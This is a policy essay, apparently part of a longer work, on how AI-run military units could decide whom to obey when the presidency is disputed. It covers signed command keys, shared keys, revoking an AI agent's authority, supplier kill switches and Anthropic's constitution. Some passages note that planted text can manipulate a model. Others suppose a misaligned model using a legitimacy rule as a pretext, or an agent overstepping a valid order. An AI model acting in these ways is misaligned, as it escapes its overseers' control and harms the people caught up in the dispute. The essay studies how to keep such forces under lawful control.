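| Following a prior public rule | A rule that others made and published before the dispute | The Joint Chiefs in January 2021 |
| Judging the claims | The force's own view of who is entitled to govern | General Lott in Brazil, 1955 |
| Seeking the role of arbiter | A wish to settle the dispute itself | General Prayut in Thailand, 2014 |

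A force deserves no blame merely for having influence it can't avoid, though it can still be responsible for deaths it could easily have prevented. If it follows a prior public rule, it deserves little blame for the result, and people who dislike that result should mostly complain to whoever wrote the rule. But following a rule doesn't excuse everything. An officer who shoots unarmed protesters for the lawful president is still responsible for shooting them. Hart, whom Maurer quotes on this point, thought that an official finding that something is legally valid does not settle whether to obey it, and that a legal system's demands "must in the end be submitted to a moral scrutiny".

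It can also be hard to tell when an officer has stopped following a rule and started judging the rival claims. Milley told the congressional committee investigating the Capitol attack that the military carries out lawful orders, and added that "therein lie some judgment calls". General Mangou appealed to Côte d'Ivoire's institutions, but left Gbagbo only when defeat was near. Citing a rule is weak evidence that an officer followed it, especially if the officer stops citing it once doing so becomes dangerous.

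How much blame an officer deserves for judging the claims depends on whether another body could have decided in time, whether the officer had good evidence, and whether a mistake would have been reversible. Lott had fairly good evidence, but his case for not waiting for another body was weak, since the acting president he deposed had not yet done anything clearly unlawful. An officer who has to judge the claims because the courts have split or stopped working deserves much less blame. Even then, the officer should give reasons in public and accept a later ruling by a proper authority.

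Seeking the role of arbiter deserves the most blame, even when it turns out well. A general like Prayut discourages compromise and so helps create the crisis he later offers to end. Such generals usually appeal to necessity. Dehn quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that obeying written law is a high duty but saving the country is a higher one. Jefferson may be right in some emergencies, but Zia's lawyers used similar reasoning in 1977, and Zia then ruled for eleven years. The claim of necessity is hardest to believe when officers did the most to bring about the emergency.

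### A machine whose rule came from its designers

How much an AI force intervenes when it chooses whom to obey depends mostly on what its rule requires, although it might seem to intervene less than a general because it did not choose the rule and has no career to protect. No such force has yet faced a contested presidency, so this paragraph offers argument, not evidence. If the rule requires the force to follow the ruling of a named court, and the legislature published the rule before the dispute, the force is following a prior public rule. If the rule is to "obey the lawful government", the force has to judge the claims itself whenever the claimants disagree about who that is, even though its designers chose how it will judge.

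A rule that only the manufacturer and a few officials have seen is not public, so politicians cannot plan around it and nobody can challenge it in court. When engineers change a rule after the dispute has begun, the new version was not set in advance. If the change helps one claimant, the engineers have taken sides, perhaps without holding any public office.

Punishing a machine would achieve little, so most of the responsibility would fall on the people who wrote, approved or could have changed its rule. They would find it hard to claim that their choice was too small to matter. One officer's mistake in a human army may change nothing, but if every unit runs the same rule, a mistake in it affects all of them at once, and no colonel can hold back to see what the others do.

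Engineers could put an AI system through the same simulated dispute twice, swapping the claimants' names and parties the second time, and check that its response stayed the same. Generals can't be tested this way in a real crisis, because nobody can rerun Bangkok in 2014 with the government and the protesters exchanged. The test could reveal a preference for a person or party, but not for whoever already holds office, because a system that always sided with the incumbent would respond the same way both times.

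## What current rules tell military AI about whom to obey

Several American policy documents, and the published principles of at least one AI company, bear on what an AI force should do when the presidency is disputed, but nearly all of them assume that somebody has already settled who the president is. Suppose two people have taken the oath as president of the United States and each has named a defence secretary. One secretary orders an armed drone unit near Washington to keep a crowd away from the Capitol, and the other orders it to let the crowd through. The people who wrote the rules for the unit's software would bear much of the responsibility for what it did.

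### The chain of command in NSPM-11

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and the Pentagon to adopt systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The White House text defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through whom authority, direction and control pass in pursuit of a lawful objective.

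"Succession" here means the line from superior to subordinate, not the order in which officials inherit the presidency. A drone operator can normally follow that line upwards. When two people claim the presidency, there are two lines, and the secretary each claimant names is "properly designated" only if that claimant really is the president. Anyone applying the definition must therefore already know who the president is.

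The words "lawful objective" do not settle whom to obey when authority is contested, because the same order can be lawful from one sender and unlawful from another. Soldiers may clear a street for a president who has properly invoked the Insurrection Act, but not for someone who merely claims to be president.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum describes the chain as running from the American people "through their elected President to the warfighter". That would help if one claimant had plainly lost the election, but in a dispute like that of 1876, both claimants would say the people had elected them. In a dispute under the 25th Amendment, the phrase could identify the wrong person, because it fits the president whom the cabinet has declared unfit better than the vice-president who lawfully holds the president's powers.

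The Constitution, the election laws and Congress determine who is president, so NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI, is arguably not the place to do so. The rules for human officers also don't say whom to obey when the presidency is contested. But an officer who receives two sets of orders can telephone colleagues, ask a lawyer or stall for a day, as many did in Moscow. Software will do something even if its designers never considered conflicting orders. Judging by how such systems usually work, it would probably obey whichever orders carried codes it accepted.

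The memorandum is also easy to change. Trump replaced Biden's memorandum by signing a new one, and two rival presidents could each sign another in which the chain of command ran through themselves. Neither could ask a judge to hold the Pentagon to the current version, because it creates no rights enforceable against the government. Its classified annex was due by early September, and any rule in it for a disputed succession would be secret.

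### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 contains the Pentagon's detailed rules for autonomous weapons. Its last revision before NSPM-11, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must carry out an attack as its commander and operator intend, within limits of time and place. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing.

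Both requirements keep a human in charge, but neither determines which human. If the drone unit's operators answered to one of the two secretaries, the unit could comply fully with the directive while helping that secretary's president take the Capitol.

The directive also calls for protecting weapons from interference by "unauthorized parties", a term presumably meant for hackers and foreign enemies. In a disputed presidency, two rival defence secretaries would each regard the other as an unauthorized party, and the engineers who maintained the unit's access list would have to treat one of them that way.

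Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service, and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is one of the three each time. A modified weapon needs a fresh review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed substantially. A change in who may give it orders is not on the list. This makes sense for ordinary changes of command, which happen all the time, but officials could apparently move a whole fleet of autonomous weapons from one claimant to the other without triggering the review.

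The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or anything else that is not a weapon system. Software that only plans operations or recommends where to send units seems to fall outside it. Such software could matter more than any single drone in a struggle over a capital city.

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision, asking what would protect service members and allies if the new text sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, was less worried about an update as such. Horowitz thought one made sense given how fast the technology was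 changing, but that its value would depend on its content. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) discussed the lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

### The draft defence act and the Autonomous Warfare Command

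Congress may put some of these rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act on 10 June 2026. According to Liang, the draft would write the directive's review process into statute. It would also require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and take manual control, and that the weapons record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive, which leaves it more discretion. In the summer, Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would make it into the final act.

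In a disputed presidency, the most useful of these provisions would probably be the power to stop a weapon. The drone unit's operators could use it to prevent bloodshed at the Capitol without first working out who was president. But in choosing whether to stop the drones, they would also be deciding whether the crowd got in. Another advantage of a statute over a memorandum is that neither claimant could rewrite it alone.

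On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. It would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of a branch such as the Army (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

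People would run the command, and its approved mission is largely to build and sustain unmanned systems, so it would not be an AI force. But it could gather in one place much of the equipment that an AI force would use. In Moscow in August 1991, dozens of commanders received the same alert signal and acted on it in their own ways. If one headquarters controlled the autonomous units, a claimant who needed them might have fewer people to win over. How many fewer depends on what Congress allows. The Senate committee's draft proposes its own robotics command, which would use its systems in operations only through the existing combatant commands. That would leave control more spread out.

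Setting up a new combatant command requires a statute. The November memo notes that if Congress does not pass one, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The authority of a command that depended on delegation would be weak in a disputed presidency, because two people would claim to be the secretary who had delegated it and could revoke it.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

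AI companies write their own rules about whom a model should obey. Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" for its model Claude in January 2026. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) calls it the most sophisticated document of its kind from any company, but criticises it at length.

The constitution ranks the parties whose instructions Claude should follow: Anthropic first, then "operators" (the businesses that build products on the model), then users. This ranking settles a conflict between a business and its customer, but it is little help with two rival defence secretaries, who would both claim the same place in it, below Anthropic, a private company.

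Another passage, closer to the problem, tells Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Unlike the chain-of-command language in NSPM-11, this rule depends partly on what an order would do, so a model might refuse to attack either claimant's supporters without deciding who had won the election. But rival presidents disagree about whose power is legitimate. If Claude had to choose between them, it would be judging their claims itself, as General Lott did in Brazil, and a misaligned model could use the same permission as a pretext.

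Anthropic's constitution covers its "mainline, general-access Claude models", and the company told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri objects that the versions soldiers use therefore lack the soldier's right to refuse, and suggests that no published rules may govern them. A general might answer that no army should accept weapons that apply a supplier's private test of legitimacy. Abiri also opposes leaving the test to the supplier, and wants public institutions to decide the principles.

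Public participation could change which principles an AI is given. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to propose principles for a model. The public's principles overlapped with the company's by only about half and put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. Those qualities would be useful in a system that might receive orders from two rival presidents, though the participants were writing rules for a chatbot.

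### The supplier as a party to the contest

A company can also influence a military system after selling it, by changing the model, limiting its use or withdrawing it. The Pentagon and Anthropic have been fighting over such limits since early 2026. Liang reports that on 9 January Hegseth ordered suppliers to let the military put their models to "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract barred using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the company refused to drop either limit. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

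The government argues that the law, not a supplier's preferences, should limit what the armed forces do, and that troops cannot rely on a tool whose maker might interfere with it. Anthropic replied that its technology was not ready to power weapons that choose targets and fire without a human, and that the government was retaliating against it.

Federal courts have split over two parallel designations of Anthropic, made under different laws. In August, a court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

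NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, sums up this requirement as no "kill switches". Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

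There is a good reason for this clause in a contested presidency, since a company that could switch off one side's drones would be an arbiter nobody had elected or appointed. But the clause refers to the federal government as if there could only be one. If the drone unit's software developed a fault and one secretary approved a repair while the other forbade it, the company would have to choose between them or leave the fault alone. And if a usurper controlled the access codes, the company could no longer lawfully shut the system down, even with overwhelming evidence that the usurper had lost the election.

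Nguyen argues that the memorandum leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use. Nguyen would give that decision to Congress. Horowitz adds that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect the other branches of government. Both points matter more when control of the executive is disputed, because "any lawful use" would then mean whatever each claimant's lawyers thought was lawful.

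A company that lost the power to switch off its model would still influence how the model behaves, because the company trained it. A president also cannot quickly replace one model with another. Abiri reports that US forces kept using Claude during the strikes on Iran in March 2026, despite a government-wide ban, because the military had built it too deeply into classified systems to remove it. Trump was the undisputed president at the time, whereas two rivals with only days to settle who governed would also have to work with whatever models were already running.

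Those models may not all behave alike. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, and NSPM-11 encourages the military to use many suppliers so that it does not depend on any one. If the companies have trained their models on different principles, some systems given the same two orders could follow one president, some could follow the other and some could stop. Brazil's army split in a similar way in 1961, when General Machado Lopes refused to suppress Goulart's supporters, but he chose a side knowingly, which the AI systems might not do.

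## What a valid credential proves and what it does not

Several AI models in one force could avoid splitting between two presidents if they all applied the same mechanical test, obeying any order signed with a key on an approved list and ignoring the rest. Whom they obeyed would then depend much less on their principles and much more on which keys were on the list.

### How a digital signature works

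Software usually uses a digital signature to check who sent a message. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which sets the rules for US federal agencies, each signer has two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. Anyone can have the public key, which checks signatures but cannot make them.

A toy version of RSA, one of the methods NIST approves, shows how this is possible. Multiply two prime numbers, 3 and 11, to get 33. The public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is (33, 7). To sign an order coded as the number 4, the commander raises it to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

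4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16

The signature is 16. The receiving unit raises it to the power 3:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4

The result matches the order, so the signature is valid. If somebody had changed the order to 5 on the way, the two would not have matched. An enemy who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key, so real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long. They also sign a short digest of the message instead of the message itself.

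A valid signature therefore shows that somebody with the private key approved this exact message, but only as long as the signature scheme remains secure. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that NIST's newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that no production system used. An army that obeys signatures must be able to change schemes quickly, which means issuing everybody new keys, and that would be difficult during a disputed succession.

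### Facts outside the signature

The arithmetic that verifies a signature does not connect the key to a person. NIST points out that anyone with a working pair of keys could sign a message and claim to be the president of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which a trusted body confirms who owns a public key. Anyone who checks the signature then relies on that body as well.

A signer with a valid certificate may have lost office since it was issued. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, give the everyday example of a finance director whose authority to make payments has changed but whose login still works. (They are executives of ChainIT, which sells a system meant to fix this problem.) Like a nuclear code, a signature also cannot show that the sender is acting freely. Nor can it make an unlawful order lawful, such as an order to shoot peaceful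 protesters, which no president can give. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, note that under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, a principal's authority never overrides the law.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) distinguishes authentication, which confirms who somebody is, from authorization, which determines what that person may do. When two people claim a presidency, authentication is usually easy because everybody knows who they both are. The claimants disagree about authorization, and a signature check can't settle that because it relies on what somebody has already entered in the system.

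### The case for obeying credentials anyway

Following valid keys is still a reasonable rule for a force. The check takes a fraction of a second, which matters if missiles are on their way. Because the public keys are published, a court or an opposition party can repeat the check afterwards and catch a unit that obeyed an unsigned order. Both factions can also know before a dispute whose orders the force will obey.

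The main advantage of a signature check is that the machine does not have to decide who ought to govern. Suppose engineers instead told the drone unit near the Capitol to "obey the lawful president". South and colleagues warn against relying on instructions like this alone, because a model may interpret even a phrase such as "sensitive data" differently in different contexts, and attackers can plant text that manipulates it. "Lawful president" is much vaguer than "sensitive data", and each claimant's supporters would have good reason to feed the unit legal opinions, forged rulings and doctored news reports, none of which would change the result of a signature check.

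Commercial law offers a partial precedent. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a deal can bind a company even if its representative had no permission to make it, as long as a reasonable outsider would have thought the representative did. This spares traders from investigating everyone they deal with, and an army that investigated every order would likewise be useless in a war. But a company that loses money this way can often recover it from the representative, whereas nobody can undo a massacre that followed a properly signed order. The precedent therefore supports obeying credentials much more for routine, reversible orders than for violent ones.

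### The register becomes the prize

If a force obeys any order signed with the right keys, whoever holds those keys controls it. A thief or a kidnapper might control it for an hour. Insiders are more dangerous. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters' orders were genuine because the defence minister was one of the plotters.

The register that matches keys to offices matters more than any single key, because changing one entry could make every unit obey a different claimant. In the system South and colleagues propose, an identity provider (a service like the one behind "sign in with Google") vouches for every user. They worry mainly that it could track what everyone does, but in an army the greater danger would be that it could register a different president. A body that creates keys for other people could also forge their signatures, which is why NIST says it has to be trusted not to.

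In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) want the state to limit a supplier's influence over an army by owning the layer that authorises actions and treating commercial models as replaceable parts. That would keep a company from editing the register, but it would not help if two presidents each claimed to be the state. The register would belong to some office whose head a president could probably dismiss, and both claimants would immediately try to appoint a new head.

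### Revoking a key and passing it on

Someone has to reassign a command key when its holder dies, loses an election or has it stolen. If only the holder can reassign it, a president who dies without doing so leaves the force without a commander, and a thief can name himself the successor. If a registrar can reassign it, rival factions will fight for control of the registrar.

Keys that expire on a fixed date prevent an outgoing president from keeping command by refusing to cooperate. The American nuclear codes changed over in this way at noon on 20 January 2021. But somebody still has to activate the next key. If nobody agrees who has won when the old key expires, the force is left with no commander instead of one whose authority is in doubt.

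Cancelling a key also doesn't stop everything its holder has started. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain that software agents leave behind queued messages, scheduled jobs and tasks handed to other agents, some of which go ahead without another check of the original key. Suppose a president orders a planning system at 11:50 to move drones into the capital at one o'clock, and the system passes the job to a second one. If somebody revokes the president's key at noon, the drones may still move at one.

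In Zhu and Wang's two-stage remedy, a central ledger first retires the old authority so that nobody can issue anything new under it. Then every system that could still cause an effect sets up its own barrier against orders resting on that authority, and reports what it let through beforehand. In a small software test, retiring the authority and setting up the barrier stopped an action scheduled earlier, while only cancelling the task or only retiring the authority did not. The method covers only registered systems and cannot reverse what they have already done.

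Zhu and Wang's scheme also avoids stopping work unnecessarily. If both claimants have told a unit to guard a hospital, the unit need not leave because one of them is defeated. Work that rests on two independent authorities can continue after one of them ends, but the system has to move it explicitly onto the surviving authority. Otherwise, jobs that nobody had reviewed would continue under the defeated claimant's authority.

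### Splitting a key

A country could make the register harder to capture by requiring several people to approve any change. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to split a key into n pieces so that any k of them can rebuild it and k − 1 reveal nothing. With k = 2, the secret can be the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the line is y = 5 + 3x, the secret is 5, and three holders each receive one of the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two holders can work out the line and so the secret, but one holder cannot, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Larger values of k need curves instead of lines, and arithmetic based on remainders makes the secrecy exact.

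Shamir thought such schemes suited "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", which is a fair description of officials in a government crisis. *Secret Sharing*, a textbook chapter, opens with a real example in which, after a disaster, any five of seven keyholders around the world could restore the master key that protects the internet's address system.

For an army, it would probably be safer to give each keyholder a separate key and count the signatures. Shamir's method briefly rebuilds the whole key inside a device, and a compromised device could keep a copy. It also makes removing people harder, because enough former officials who kept their pieces could rebuild the key unless somebody had replaced it. Separate signatures also record who approved what.

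The number of signatures required determines whether two conflicting orders can both be valid. If an order needs signatures from k of n keyholders, two valid orders carry at least 2k signatures, so at least 2k − n keyholders must have signed both. If fewer than that many are willing to sign contradictory orders, at most one of the two can be valid. The scheme works with up to n − k keyholders absent, and any n − k + 1 can block an order by refusing to sign.

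| With seven keyholders | 5 signatures needed | 4 signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest who must sign both of two conflicting orders | 3 | 1 |
| Most who can be absent | 2 | 3 |
| Fewest who can block every order | 3 | 4 |

Requiring five approvals makes contradictory orders very unlikely but paralysis more likely. With four, the force can keep working after heavier losses, but one dishonest person can validate both sides' orders by approving both.

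The most extreme rule is to require every keyholder. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul its election because one of three trustees had lost a key and the software needed all three to count the votes. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the association would require only two of the three for the rerun. That trustee made an honest mistake, but in a struggle over an army somebody might lose a key on purpose, and that would be hard to prove.

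Shamir also described giving senior people more pieces. In his example, signing a company cheque takes three pieces, and the president has three, each vice-president two and each executive one. The president can sign alone, and any three executives can sign together, so the company could issue contradictory instructions without anybody signing twice. That risk is tolerable with cheques, but with an army it recreates the problem that the shared key was supposed to solve.

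### Seven offices in a dispute

A hypothetical republic gives one key each to its president, vice-president, defence secretary, armed forces chief, speaker of the lower house, senate leader and chief justice. Requiring several signatures on every order would be too slow in a war, so the republic requires them only to change the registered commander. In each case below, two factions want to register different people as commander.

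| How the keyholders divide | 4 signatures needed | 5 signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| President, vice-president, defence secretary and armed forces chief against the other three | President's side commands | Deadlock |
| President, defence secretary and armed forces chief against the other four | Vice-president's side commands | Deadlock |
| President and chief justice against the other five | Vice-president's side commands | Vice-president's side commands |
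| President, defence secretary and armed forces chief against vice-president, speaker and senate leader, with the chief justice missing | Deadlock | Deadlock |
| The same three against three, but the chief justice signs for both | Two valid, conflicting orders | Deadlock |

The second division resembles Moscow in 1993, when the vice-president, the speaker and the constitutional court all opposed Boris Yeltsin. A four-signature rule would have given the army to parliament. With five, neither side could have changed the register, so Yeltsin's name would have stayed in it. Deadlock therefore favours whoever is already registered, unless that entry has expired, in which case the force has no commander.

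The table also assumes that the seven keyholders are independent, which they may not be. If a president can dismiss the defence secretary and the armed forces chief, and their replacements receive working keys, he effectively controls three keys. Three are enough to block any change under the five-signature rule, so the other four keyholders could not replace him even if they all agreed that he had lost an election, though they could under the four-signature rule. The republic could freeze the list of keyholders once a dispute began, but a defence secretary whom the president had lawfully dismissed would then keep a key.

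Two people may also claim to be speaker, or two courts may each claim to be supreme. Whoever decides which claimant receives the key might decide the whole dispute. A shared key makes it harder for one person to take control of a force, but it still requires an agreed list of who holds each office.

### Tracing an order through a chain of AI agents

In an AI force, most orders would reach a weapon through other software, so a unit would need to check more than the commander's signature. South and colleagues designed a way for websites and other services to confirm that an AI agent is acting for a particular person. It uses three digital documents, called tokens. The first identifies the user and the second identifies the agent. The third is a statement, signed by the user, that the agent may do certain things on their behalf. This third token includes an expiry date or a place to check whether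 the user has withdrawn it, and it can also include the address of a log where services record what the agent did.

Adapted to an army, this would let a drone confirm that a planning system sent its instruction, that an officer had authorised the system to send it, and that a defence secretary had authorised the officer. Investigators could later follow the same chain up to the president, where it would end because no higher official exists to sign the president's token.

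*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result that one unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent further down the chain. The result concerns software agents, but a president whose authority is contested would have much the same effect on a chain of command. Even if every later link were valid, the unit would not know whether the president had the right to start the chain.

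The technology is also not ready for long chains of delegation. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, found no deployed standard for verifying one that passes through several agents. According to figures they cite, only about 22 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and about 46 per cent run them on shared keys, which makes it hard to tell which agent did what. These organisations are businesses, and armed forces may be more careful.

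Even a perfect chain of credentials would leave some choices to the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that having a key does not show that a model is using a tool for an authorised purpose. If a secretary validly signs an order to "secure the parliament", an AI system might still decide on its own to lock the doors with the members inside.

More recent research has focused on limiting and withdrawing permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys systems in which an intermediary holds the key and carries out only requests that match what the user allowed, so the agent never has a key to misuse. In an army, anyone trying to seize control would have reason to capture that intermediary too.

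### Using outside evidence of legitimacy

A system can account for doubts about a commander without deciding who the rightful one is. One way is to separate the key from the evidence that its holder still has the office. Blackburn and colleagues' payment system checks a current record of authority when somebody tries to act, rather than relying on what was true when the credential was issued. If the record is out of date or unclear, the system can return "Stale/Unknown", which a company can treat as a reason to wait. Zhu and Wang also let a system report that it cannot tell whether an old authority has ended, and they do not let a timeout change that answer to a yes.

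A country could adapt this by asking its election authority, legislature and highest court each to publish a signed weekly statement naming the president. The AI force would only compare the statements. While they agreed, it would obey orders backed by valid keys as usual. If they named different people or lapsed, it would treat command as contested. Routine defence and the protection of hospitals would then continue under the existing officers, but an order to arrest a claimant or clear a crowd from parliament would need five of the seven keys and a human officer's consent.

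In Côte d'Ivoire in December 2010, the electoral commission and the Constitutional Council would have published different names within a day of each other. A force built this way could have recognized that it should not fire mortars into Abobo for either man, without working out which body was right. A force that checked only keys would probably have obeyed Laurent Gbagbo, who controlled the ministries.

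Somebody would still have to judge which orders affect who governs. Moving troops to a power station, for example, may protect the electricity supply or cut off a rival's broadcasts. But this is a narrower question than who won an election, and lawyers could settle many examples in advance. Wei and Shu would send ambiguous cases to a higher level of review, which works unless it is unclear who occupies the highest level.

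The bodies that publish the statements would also become targets. If one missing statement were enough for command to count as contested, a faction about to lose could restrain the army by controlling a single court clerk. Requiring two of the three bodies to withhold or change their statements would make that harder. But a president who controlled two of them could then keep full command even if the third objected.

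## How factions can manufacture the legal conditions a force responds to

A faction that cannot steal a command key may still be able to create the conditions that make an order lawful. In a declared emergency, soldiers may be allowed to close streets or detain people in ways that would have been crimes the day before. The declaration is a legal trigger, an official act or finding that changes what a force is permitted or required to do. Warrants, findings of rebellion and votes declaring an office vacant work in a similar way. The more strictly a force follows its rules, the more control it gives to anyone who can produce these triggers.

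A faction can stage the event that a rule describes, as Suthep's followers did in Thailand when they blocked voting and helped create the deadlock that General Prayut cited. It can capture the body that certifies the event, for example by filling an electoral commission with its own people. Or it can exploit a gap between two rules written for different purposes, so that a series of steps that each look lawful produces an unlawful result. Leaders in South Korea, Brazil and Honduras combined these methods in different ways. In all three countries, officers changed the outcome by doing less than they were ordered to do, or by doing something different.

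### South Korea, December 2024

The opposition majority in South Korea's National Assembly was blocking President Yoon Suk Yeol's programme, cutting his budget and impeaching his officials. The constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or similar emergency, when soldiers are needed to restore order. The cabinet must deliberate first, and a majority of all Assembly members can demand that martial law end.

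A North Korean attack would have helped Yoon meet that test. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that an appeals court found on 4 December 2026 that he had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke it and create a pretext. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) dates the operation to around October 2024. North Korea protested but did not attack. When Yoon declared martial law on television on the night of 3 December 2024, he had to rely on the Assembly's conduct and on suspicions of election fraud.

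In its April 2025 verdict, translated in *SPECIAL NOTE*, the Constitutional Court found that none of this amounted to an emergency. The Assembly had proposed 22 impeachments during Yoon's term, but only two trials were in progress. The Assembly had not yet voted on the new budget, and the old one was still in force.

Yoon also needed the cabinet's involvement. He briefly told the prime minister and nine ministers his plan, but the court did not accept this as deliberation, and nobody signed the declaration. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that Yoon later falsified the official proclamation to hide the lapse, then destroyed it. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026), judges thought he had probably tried to meet the minimum requirements for declaring martial law.

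The South Korean army's martial law decree banned "all political activities, including the activities of the National Assembly", as quoted in Inquirer's *The six-hour shambles that showed S. Korean democracy's strength*. Martial law cannot lawfully do that, because only a sitting Assembly can vote to end it. But a police officer at the gate had just been given the decree and seldom had to interpret the constitution. The Asia Business Daily's *On Martial Law Day, Police Blocked National Assembly* describes testimony that a senior officer with legal training told colleagues the decree had legal effect in an emergency. The Seoul police chief then ordered his men by radio to follow it.

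### The slow soldiers of Seoul

The Assembly had to gather a majority before soldiers could stop it. Special forces helicopters needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times because the crews would not clearly explain their purpose. Won (2025) estimates in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* that the refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had been ordered to bring out lawmakers, told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly sits.

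Soldiers broke windows and entered the building. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon phoned him, said there did not yet seem to be a quorum, and told him to break down the door and drag people out. Kwak asked his field commanders about firing warning shots or cutting the electricity, and they said no, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*. Prospect's *How ordinary people stopped a coup in South Korea* reports that lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law at 1:02 a.m., about two and a half hours after the declaration. Yoon lifted it at about 4:30 a.m.

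An AI force instructed to carry out any martial law proclamation from the president would probably have sealed the chamber before lawmakers could vote. Even if they had got in and voted to end martial law, the force might have stayed until Yoon formally lifted it, because the constitution requires the president to comply with the vote but does not say that martial law ends automatically. A force that first checked for ministers' signatures would have stayed in barracks, but mainly because Yoon did not expect the check. He later produced a false document for investigators, and could have produced one before the proclamation if he had known the force would look for signatures.

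The officers who slowed the operation used different kinds of judgement. Colonel Kim applied an ordinary airspace rule and did not need a view on the constitution. When the counterintelligence commander wanted to seize the election commission's servers, all seven of his legal officers objected, partly because a search requires specific allegations, which is also a fairly narrow rule. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young went further, advising an army corps that the declaration itself was unconstitutional, and the corps sent no troops. Ryu's advice proved right, but it required her to decide a dispute between the president and the Assembly. Won, who praises all of them, accepts that it is "not even desirable" for junior officials to question orders in normal times.

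The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. Crowds had blocked vehicles and helped lawmakers over the walls, so the soldiers' and police officers' own contribution is hard to judge.

### The verdicts since

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the judges based the conviction on his sending troops to stop the Assembly from working. They did not treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection in itself, since that might deter a president from using the army against a real threat. Yoon appealed, and EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports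 that prosecutors are asking for the death penalty.

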